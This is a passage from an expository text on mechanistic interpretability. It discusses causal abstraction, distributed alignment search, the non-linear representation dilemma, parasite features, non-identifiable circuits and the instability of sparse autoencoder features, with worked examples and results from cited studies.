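An average score can also mislead, because an algorithm that scores 95% may be wrong every time on one small group of inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that for safety we may need a perfect match on some kinds of input and can accept a looser one elsewhere, so it helps to report which swaps failed as well as how many.

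### When a variable has no units of its own

In the hand-built network, each comparison has two units to itself. A trained network may spread both comparisons over the same units, and then swapping whole units mixes them up. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

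h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°
h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. If we plot the two inputs as a point on a graph, the hidden units give the position of that point after a turn of 20 degrees.

The network is right on all four inputs. We might propose that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second. On the base (0, 1), h1 is about −0.34 and h2 is 0.94. On the source (1, 1), h1 is 0.60. If we put that value into the base run, the sum is only 1.54 and the answer is "false". But if h1 had held the first input, the swap would have changed that input to 1 and the answer to "true".

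The proposal fails, but the network keeps the two inputs separate. If we turn the graph back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly the first and second inputs. We can swap the first coordinate, turn the result forward again and let the network continue. The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is "true". The network is the same as before, and we have changed only the variables we use to describe its activations.

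Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a redescription a translation if we can always recover the original activations from it. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network redescribed by a translation. They propose this as the definition of carrying out a computation, relative to some class of permitted translations. One such class is the linear translations, which include rotations and make each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones. The choice of class matters because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if all translations are permitted.

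Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, automatically finds a rotation that nobody could find by trial and error in a large network. A researcher first picks an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher picks the algorithm before searching for its location. A computer then carries out many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates and compares the network's answers with those the algorithm predicts. It adjusts the rotation step by step to reduce the mismatches, much as training adjusts weights, but the network stays fixed. Coordinates not assigned to any variable keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural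 networks* (2025) describes them as the place for activity that does not affect the behaviour under study.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a later version of the method to the language model Alpaca. This version also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network they had trained on the pair task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network gave correct answers even for objects that were not in its training data. The table gives the best interchange-intervention accuracy for three proposals about the first hidden layer.

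| What the layer is supposed to hold | With a learned rotation | With the nearest match to whole units | With a search through groups of neighbouring units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results of both comparisons | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| The result of the first comparison only | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 46% | 50% |

An algorithm built on any of these proposals can solve the task, so a researcher couldn't have distinguished the proposals by the network's answers alone. The rotation revealed the two comparisons, while a researcher who had looked only at whole units would have concluded that the network didn't make them. The third proposal failed even with the rotation.

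These figures are limited because they are the best of three searches and come from the same interchange interventions that the search used to find the rotation. A flexible search might also have produced a match even if the network didn't carry out the algorithm, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues repeated it on networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than chance. The search couldn't raise the score in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, presumably because a layer that large contains some useful pattern by accident. A high score is therefore stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size.

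Even a perfect score may not show what a variable holds. The same researchers studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. They proposed that BERT determines whether one word implies the other, checks for a "not", and reverses its answer if it finds one. After a rotation, this algorithm scored 100%.

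They then examined the part of the activations that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word (98%). An interchange intervention that moves both words together also moves their relation, whether or not the model has worked it out yet. On the pair task, the part that held the first comparison didn't contain the identity of the first object (51%), which supports the view that the network had kept only the relation. So the claim "the network represents that the first pair is equal" passed a test that "BERT represents that a taxi is a car" failed, although the initial scores for both were nearly perfect.

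### A circuit that goes straight to the answer

A rotation seems a modest change of description, but Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a more troubling case. In it, a circuit for the pair task has two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair is equal, but nothing in the circuit uses it. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output C copies D2.

The circuit doesn't appear to compare the second pair, but we can recover that comparison by defining new variables. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 match and 0 if they differ. B2 gives the right result for the second pair because the answer depends on both comparisons. For example, if the first pair is equal and the answer is "yes", the second pair must be equal too. We can also get D1 and D2 back from B1 and B2, so the translation loses no information, and in the new variables the circuit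 is exactly the pair-comparison algorithm.

It also passes the interchange test. On the base (0, 0, 1, 1), D1 and D2 are both 1, so B1 and B2 are too. We take B1 = 0 from the source (1, 0, 0, 0), keep B2 at 1, and translate back to D1 and D2, which both become 0. The circuit then outputs "no", as the algorithm does when B1 = 0 and B2 = 1.

If a researcher sets only D1 to 0, the answer stays "yes", because nothing depends on D1. Even this agrees with the algorithm. When D1 changes alone, B1 and B2 both switch from "equal" to "unequal", and two unequal pairs also get a "yes". To hold B1 at 0 on every input, the researcher has to set D1 to 0 and also give D2 a new rule, so that it is 1 when the members of the second pair differ. (The recipe printed in the paper sets B1 to 1 instead.)

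The roundabout interventions are a reason to deny that this circuit carries out the pair-comparison algorithm, but not a decisive one. An interchange intervention in rotated coordinates also changes many units at once, by amounts that depend on the base input, and we accepted it as evidence about trained networks.

We could instead permit only linear translations. That would exclude this one, because "D1 and D2 match" isn't a weighted sum of D1 and D2. Most research on language models already does this, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear translation. They do mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear way. A definition that excluded non-linear translations would force us to say that those networks don't store the symbols as variables, even though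 the definition may be wrong.

The description of the circuit also leaves out how the four inputs produce D2, treating that step as a single gate. The circuit would compare the second pair in the ordinary sense if that gate contained two smaller gates that each compared a pair, but not if it contained a stored table of sixteen answers.

### When a part represents something

People who doubt that the circuit compares the second pair may mean that nothing in it represents the result. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three requirements from Harding's work to judge whether part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. In the pair-comparison network, h3 and h4 together meet all three for the property "the second pair is equal".

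Asking whether a part of the network is wrong helps to locate mistakes. When the network wrongly answers "no" on (0, 200, 0, 1), h1 and h2 aren't both 0, and h3 and h4 aren't both 0, so it has correctly represented both pairs as unequal. The mistake happens when the later layers combine the two results, which shows that a network can give a wrong answer without misrepresenting either pair.

In a trained network it is harder to say when a part is wrong. Suppose a network matches the algorithm except on one pair of unequal objects. This pair puts the part into the state it is normally in for equal objects, and the network gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents these objects as equal, but a second algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, and according to it the part correctly represents "equal, or this particular pair".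 To call the state a misrepresentation, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer two possible grounds for this preference. A larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm may be a better guide to new cases.

In the circuit that goes straight to the answer, no single part both carries information about a comparison and affects the output. D1 carries information about the first pair, but the circuit doesn't use it. D2 determines the answer, but if all sixteen inputs are equally common, D2 alone carries no information about whether the second pair is equal. Only D1 and D2 together carry that information, and the output doesn't depend on D1. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the circuit can still represent the comparisons indirectly, if we count an operation on the circuit as the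 representation instead of a state of its parts. This is consistent, but it gives up most of what people mean when they say that something inside a system stands for sameness.

They conclude that the circuit does carry out the algorithm, in a minimal sense. Someone who knows the translation can predict and control the circuit through B1 and B2, and can change either one without disturbing the other. They think the feeling that it "doesn't really" compare the pairs is a judgement about explanation. They see nothing more to ask for if we only want to account for this circuit's sixteen answers, but we usually want to know what a system will do in untested cases.

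Suppose a child has learned the pair task with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has a general way of comparing the second pair, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. We have no reason to expect this of the circuit, because it has no separate step that could take the arrows as input. So "it compares the pairs" is true of the circuit only in a sense that doesn't support the predictions people would normally draw from it.

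This suggests judging a proposed match by whether it predicts behaviour outside the cases used to find it. For example, a language model that can tell whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers should also be able to do this for a price in Turkish lira if it applies the same steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would respond to such variations.

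## Checking that the match is neither guaranteed nor one of many

A match between a network and an algorithm is good evidence only if it could have failed and rival algorithms don't match just as well. Philosophers encountered both problems when they asked what makes a physical object carry out a computation, long before anyone tested neural networks this way.

The loosest answer is the simple mapping account. It requires only that we can label an object's physical states so that they follow one another as the computation's states do. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that this account is attractive because it relies on the well-understood idea of a structure-preserving map and covers many kinds of computational model. But the account also seems to count rocks as computing systems.

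### Rocks, walls and clocks

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can therefore match it to a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, by labelling all the rock's states in the first minute "A", all those in the second minute "B", and so on. In seven minutes the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim in less detail, saying that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

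Labels like these would even let a rock run the pair-comparison algorithm. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), we label three successive minutes "first pair equal", "second pair unequal" and "no". But the labels don't cover what the rock would have done with a different input. Chalmers objects that a computation requires reliable connections between states. Whenever the object is in a state labelled A, however it got there, it must go into one labelled B. The same must hold for steps that didn't come up while we watched. Putnam's rock fails on both counts, since a little extra sunshine at 12:03 could have put it into a state with no label.

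Chalmers then shows that these conditions are easier to meet than they look. Suppose an object contains a clock that always steps through the same states, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive states as the machine's run from one starting state. If that run misses some of the machine's states, we use dial setting 2 for a run that starts from one of them, and so on until every state is covered. Every step of the machine then has a reliable physical counterpart, even though the only thing that changes in the object during a run is the clock.

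According to Geiger and colleagues, Chalmers's solution was to consider machines whose states have several components. The object must then have a suitable part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement when it assigns the results of the two comparisons to separate groups of units.

In a debate about whether the right computation is enough for a mind, Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) rejected the appeal to what would have happened. Whatever the answer for minds, we need that appeal here, because "the network compares the second pair" is partly a claim about what would happen if the second pair were different. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, add that the physical facts alone don't settle how to divide a system into states or map those states onto a computation. They think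 Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement limits these choices but still leaves them to an observer. That may be right, but an intervention can still refute a claim that depends on an observer's choice. The main danger is having so much choice that no intervention could refute anything.

### A lookup table that matches rival algorithms

Sutter and colleagues prove that this happens if we permit every translation of a network's activations. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

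1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables, and its layers come in an order that suits the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

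Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has a translation that makes the network pass every interchange intervention. Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable. They show that the second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer (the usual design for language models) if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

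On the pair task, such a translation might use a lookup table. Suppose a network solves the task and has a hidden layer with a different state for each of the sixteen inputs. We write a table that lists each hidden state next to its input. We then test the claim that this layer holds a copy of the first object, using the base (0, 0, 1, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0). We look up the base's hidden state in the table and find its input, 0011. We replace the first digit with the source's 1, look up the hidden state for 1011 and put it into the network. The network answers "no", because it solves the task and "no" is the right answer for 1011. If the layer held a copy of the first object, the swap would also produce "no". All 256 swaps succeed for the same reason.

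The same table supports the claim that the layer holds the results of the two comparisons. The first pair is equal in the base and unequal in the source, so this time we change the second digit and look up 0111. Again the answer is "no", as the comparison algorithm predicts, and all 256 swaps succeed. The interchange test could distinguish these two claims in the thirteen-unit network, but here both score 100%.

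Some algorithms need more than sixteen entries. If a variable holds the sum of the inputs, a swap may require a combination that no input has. The third assumption then guarantees that some activations give the required answer, and we can add them to the table.

This trick fails on the thirteen-unit network, at least in its first hidden layer, because that layer is in the same state for 0000 and 1100. No table could recover the first object from that layer, so no translation could have raised the first-object hypothesis's score from 50% to 100%. The 50% score was therefore real evidence about the layer.

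### Matches in networks that can't do the task

A translation may exist even if no one can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations (which they call alignment maps) on the version of the pair task in which each object is a list of random numbers. They compared maps that use whole units, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network.

With linear maps, the score for the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer of the trained network, but with a non-linear map it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might have taken the drop as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons.

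The algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, no better than guessing. Further experiments suggested that the first object could still be recovered from the activations, and the researchers attribute the low score to a non-linear map that was too small. A low score can therefore mean that the search was too weak.

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments also include networks that don't. In pair-task networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80%. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two largest models tested learned the task, yet a non-linear map gave near-perfect scores for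 untrained models of every size.

Oddly, an untrained model that can't do the task can still give the algorithm's answers. A near-perfect score is possible only because most swaps in the test use different sentences for the base and the source. When the two are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, and the model gives its own unreliable answer. When they differ, the map determines which activations go into the model, and it is trained to insert ones that produce the right name. Much of the ability to do the task must therefore be in the map. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses computational complexity to make a related point about the older arguments, that the computing happens in working out the labels and the rock contributes almost nothing.

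The largest Pythia model in the study, with 410 million parameters, began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this makes the linear map more trustworthy, but they say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

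### Many explanations of one small network

A network that solves its task can still match several algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate explanation. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. Its task is to compute XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

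The researchers looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own, and then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the steps. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

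One reason for such large numbers is that a unit's activation has to be divided into "0" and "1" somewhere. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we draw the line between 0 and 1, the unit computes "or". If we draw it between 1 and 2, it computes "and".

Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for given algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

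These networks are tiny, but the problem also occurs in a somewhat larger one. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. This doesn't show that language models have the same problem, but anyone who thinks they don't needs to explain why.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose either different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm. That definition is too broad for our purposes, because two locations can both be correct. In the thirteen-unit network, the first hidden layer passes on the results of both comparisons, so we could match those results to either hidden layer.

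Other differences are only a matter of notation, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which ones. Suppose each variable of an algorithm has its own group of units. We can rewrite the activations within a group in any reversible way, and can also reorder the units if we keep track of their groups, and any match based on those groups will still hold. For example, we can describe h1 and h2 by their sum and difference.

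Mixing the groups is riskier. Zaghw and colleagues take two variables, X1 and X2, and replace X1 with a new variable that is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. To hold X1 at 0, we must now copy the current value of X2 into the new variable instead of setting it to a fixed value as usual. The circuit that went straight to the answer required similarly roundabout interventions. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every reversible change outside the harmless kind breaks at least one possible match, though it may leave a particular match intact.

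So the total of more than 45,000 explanations for one XOR network overstates how much they conflict. But two algorithms with different steps both matched that network perfectly, and changing the notation within groups of units can't make their steps the same.

### Different analysts, different circuits

Researchers can't check every explanation of a language model, so they choose a method and settings, and usually report one circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much those choices matter. The motive was legal. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second analyst would have written something different.

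The study used GPT-2 Small and the task of working out who receives the bottle of milk, for which researchers had earlier found the circuit of 26 attention heads. Mahale varied seven choices, such as how to disable parts of the model and how to measure a circuit's success, and took every option from published software. A fixed program then described each circuit in a short statement: whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and how many components it involved. Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit.

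Two of these combinations picked at random give different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the circuit is widely distributed and in the early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it is small and in the late layers. Fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but statements still differed in 59% of pairs.

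Much of this disagreement is about size, and a small circuit may just be part of a larger one. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they were mainly in. The statements still disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for randomly chosen circuits, so the methods do pick up something about the model.

The different circuits don't seem to do the same job, because any two tended to succeed on different sentences, with hardly more overlap than chance would produce. But the smallest circuits chose the right one of two names only about half the time, so nobody should accept them as explanations, however defensible the settings that produced them. The largest circuits all produced the same statement, partly because they touched so much of the model. The study therefore shows that these methods are unreliable as people might use them, but it doesn't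 show that equally good explanations of GPT-2 Small disagree this often. It also covers only one model and one task.

### A false match with a simple map

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't enough to permit only linear maps, the simple precaution that the experiments on untrained models suggest. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs into two kinds and one that changes the output.

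Their first example is the deliberately absurd claim that a language model uses singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Suppose a layer contains two values, g and n. The value g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but nothing later in the network uses it. The value n controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both phrases are singular, so n is −0.5 for each.

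Swapping g between the sentences doesn't change the verb. But we can also describe the layer by the sum g + n and the difference g − n, which amounts to rotating and rescaling the coordinates. Next, we swap only the sum.

| | g + n | g − n | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man", with the sum from "the woman" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | are |
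| "The woman", with the sum from "the man" | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | is |

Both swaps give the verb that the absurd algorithm predicts, even though the network never uses gender to choose a verb. This happens because the difference in g affects n through the sum.

The researchers found a match of this kind in Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both gender and number correctly. They used a rotation followed by a linear change to just two of the rotated coordinates. They also proved that a linear map can produce such a match whenever the two directions exist and separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

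The verb example would fool nobody, because the model writes "the woman is" without intervention. The second example is more worrying. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, might plausibly do the same. If it does, replacing its "carry" with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find a variable that worked like this, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded on sums that were not in its training data.

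The researchers then moved activations to different points in the plane of the two coordinates given by the map and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart in one direction, but the answer changed by ten when activations moved in the perpendicular direction. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

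They also removed the plane from the model's activations. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on this plane to carry, though it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model may still carry in some other way.

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent. The researchers do not define causal independence exactly, but they offer conditions that they think are generally sufficient for it. Deciding whether a match is parasitic in an unfamiliar task may therefore take some judgement.

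### Does it matter if other explanations fit?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict or control a system. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

The reply works for people who only want control. Someone who wants Llama to answer 81 can use the parasite feature to get that answer. But someone who believes this feature is how the model carries digits will wrongly expect the model to get worse at addition when the feature is removed. Explanations that make the same predictions about one set of interventions can make different predictions about others, so we can't call them equivalent in the way the two versions of mechanics are.

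Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted translations but still hold that a network carries out an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if some translation lets us control the network through the algorithm's variables. They even think the theorem shows how to get this control, at least in principle. But they doubt that such a match explains much, as with the circuit that went straight to the answer. To predict what a system will do with new inputs, we need the network itself to map those inputs to the algorithm's variables. We have little reason to expect this if the translation has nothing to do with how the network works.

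Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that causal abstraction without limits on the map is "vacuous". Both groups still agree that a perfect score is not enough for a good explanation, and both want to check whether a match holds up on new inputs. They differ mainly over whether to say that a network "implements" an algorithm when a match is easy to find, which is largely a choice of concepts.

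In the minimal sense, a network that carries out X may also carry out several rivals of X. Anyone who says that a model "really only does X" therefore needs evidence that it doesn't carry out those rivals.

### Four checks on a match

The false matches above passed some tests and failed others.

| False match | What it passed | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table says that a layer holds the first object | All 256 swaps on the pair task | A rival algorithm scores just as well |
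| A non-linear map finds an algorithm in an untrained Pythia model | New sentences with familiar names | The model can't do the task |
| Pythia-1B uses plural verbs for women | A linear map and new sentences | The model doesn't do this without intervention |
| Llama-3.1-8B carries by means of a certain plane | A linear map and new sums | Addition survives the removal of the plane |

A sensible first step is to confirm that the model does the task without intervention. Four checks are then worth making for any proposed match.

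One control is to run the same search on untrained networks of the same design, with an equally flexible map. If a map reaches 80% on an untrained pair-task network, then 85% on a trained one is weak evidence of what the network learned. This control is less useful against parasite features, because they can depend on directions that exist only after training.

**It helps to limit the map before the search begins.** The limit can have a practical justification, even though Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. For example, one reason to allow only linear maps is that later layers can easily use linearly encoded information. It also helps to report scores for maps of increasing complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. They never agreed on how complex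 a probe should be, but one proposal was to report the full trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

A match should be tested on new kinds of input. Holding back some of the original data isn't enough, since both parasite features worked on held-out data. In the experiments on Pythia, non-linear maps did well on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names that were absent from the search. The lookup table for the pair task would fail in the same way on (2, 0, 0, 0), because it has no entry for that input.

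**An analyst should test rival algorithms with the same method.** At least one should be a serious alternative, and another should be something the model plainly doesn't do, like choosing verbs by gender. If the search finds a match for the absurd algorithm too, the score reflects the power of the method. To check the analyst's own choices, Mahale suggests listing all the defensible settings in advance, repeating the analysis with each combination, and reporting how often the most common conclusion appears. In the study of GPT-2 Small, the figure was 41%, below the 80% required by Mahale's most lenient standard.

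Sometimes two rival algorithms pass every check made so far, as "compare each pair" and "check whether each pair has an even sum" do if all the inputs are 0s and 1s. An analyst can still claim what the two have in common. In this example, both process the pairs separately and then compare the results, so the analyst can claim that the network does too.

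## Judging whether the features found inside a network are real parts of it

Researchers can test an algorithm only after someone has proposed one, and with a large language model they often don't know which variables to propose. So they first break the model's activations into candidate parts, called features, and then try to work out what each one stands for. When they report a feature for the colour green or the Golden Gate Bridge, it can sound as if they had found a component with that label in the model.

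### Why researchers look beyond single neurons

A network's neurons are the obvious candidates for its real parts, but many of them seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a set of proportions in which the activations change together. Two activations are enough to store three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

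| Feature | Direction | Reading if only A is present | Reading if A and B are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −1 |

A later unit reads a feature by using the numbers in its direction as weights. ReLU removes the negative readings, so the network can separate the three features as long as they occur one at a time. If A and B occur together, the reading for each is half as strong as it should be. Superposition therefore suits features that are usually absent. It would also explain the confusing neurons, since the first activation in this example changes with all three features.

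A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that researchers train to find such directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe how it works. It turns a list of activations x into another list f, usually a much longer one, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, and σ is a function, such as ReLU, that leaves most entries of f at 0. Researchers call each entry a latent. Every latent has a direction, and the rebuilt activations x̂ are the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's value, plus a constant. Training reduces

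‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first part measures how far the copy is from the original, and S(f) is a penalty for many latents being active at once. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, λ, and the number of latents, called the dictionary size. A person or another language model labels a latent by reading the passages on which that latent is most active.

The latents are units of the autoencoder, so finding one doesn't yet show that the language model has a corresponding part.

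### What "there is a feature for green" requires

Under Quine's criterion, this sentence requires there to be something that is a feature and is for green, but leaves open what sort of thing that is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the thing inside the model the vehicle of a representation, and what it represents the content. On a road sign, the painted metal is the vehicle and the bend ahead is the content.

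If a feature is a content, meaning the property represented, then the claim that the feature exists is true whatever happens inside the model. Grass is green, so the property green exists. An interesting claim about the model has to be about a vehicle, meaning the internal state that represents the property.

If a feature is merely a direction, the claim that a network contains it is trivially true. A layer has a direction for every way of combining its activations, just as a map has a bearing of 213 degrees whether or not a road follows it. To make the claim informative, we have to add something about what the direction does.

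In the pair-comparison network, the difference h1 − h2 corresponds to a direction and indicates which of the first two objects is larger, but the later layers use only the sum h1 + h2. An engineer who reported "a feature for which object is larger" would have found information that the network doesn't use.

| What the speaker may mean | What must exist | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
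| There is a direction we can label "green" | A direction | Nothing |
| A direction carries information about green | A direction along which activity varies with whether the text concerns green | New texts in which the activity and the topic come apart |
| The model uses a direction to represent green | A direction of that kind on which the model's answers about green depend | Interventions on the direction that leave those answers unchanged |

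Only the last of these describes a part with a function, and a full account of representation also requires that the part can misrepresent. Even then the label may be wrong, because a list of passages about cats may fit more than one label. Williams and colleagues ask, for example, what makes a vehicle represent cats and not cat-shaped things.

### Does the network fix the breakdown?

If the network determines which parts there are, two searches through the same activations should find the same ones. An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed, so researchers can repeat a search and change only the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7.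 This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A value of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because two random directions there are almost always nearly at right angles.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared.

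| Study | Language model | Dictionary size | Latents that reappear with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |

We can't attribute the differences between rows to the language models alone, because the layers, dictionary sizes and matching rules also differed. For example, Paulo and Belrose required a pair to match in both the encoder and the decoder, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Within Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less and that longer training increased the overlap. An older type of autoencoder also gave more consistent results than the newer type they mainly used.

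Some of the latents that don't reappear are meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner under another seed responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words. A researcher who ran the search once could easily have missed the legal latent. But a convincing label is weak evidence that a latent is part of how the model works. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, researchers have obtained plausible labels even for latents from autoencoders trained on language models with random weights.

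Most of the GPT-2 latents were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two groups by removing latents from each. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned parts of words far more often than explanations of stable ones (39% against 11%).

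Yet the unstable latents are more than noise. Taken together, those from one seed occupy much the same region of the activations as those from another, even though the individual directions differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues then made artificial data from features they had chosen, some confined to a small number of dimensions. Autoencoders found the region these features occupied but not the individual features. This matters for the argument that real parts would reappear in every run, because the autoencoders gave different answers even though the data had correct ones.

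### Bigger dictionaries and "Einstein"

Dictionary size also affects what researchers find. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 latents, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the smaller one's 768. Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its copies of the activations, so it had been missing information. We should expect this of a small dictionary, and a complete one could still exist.

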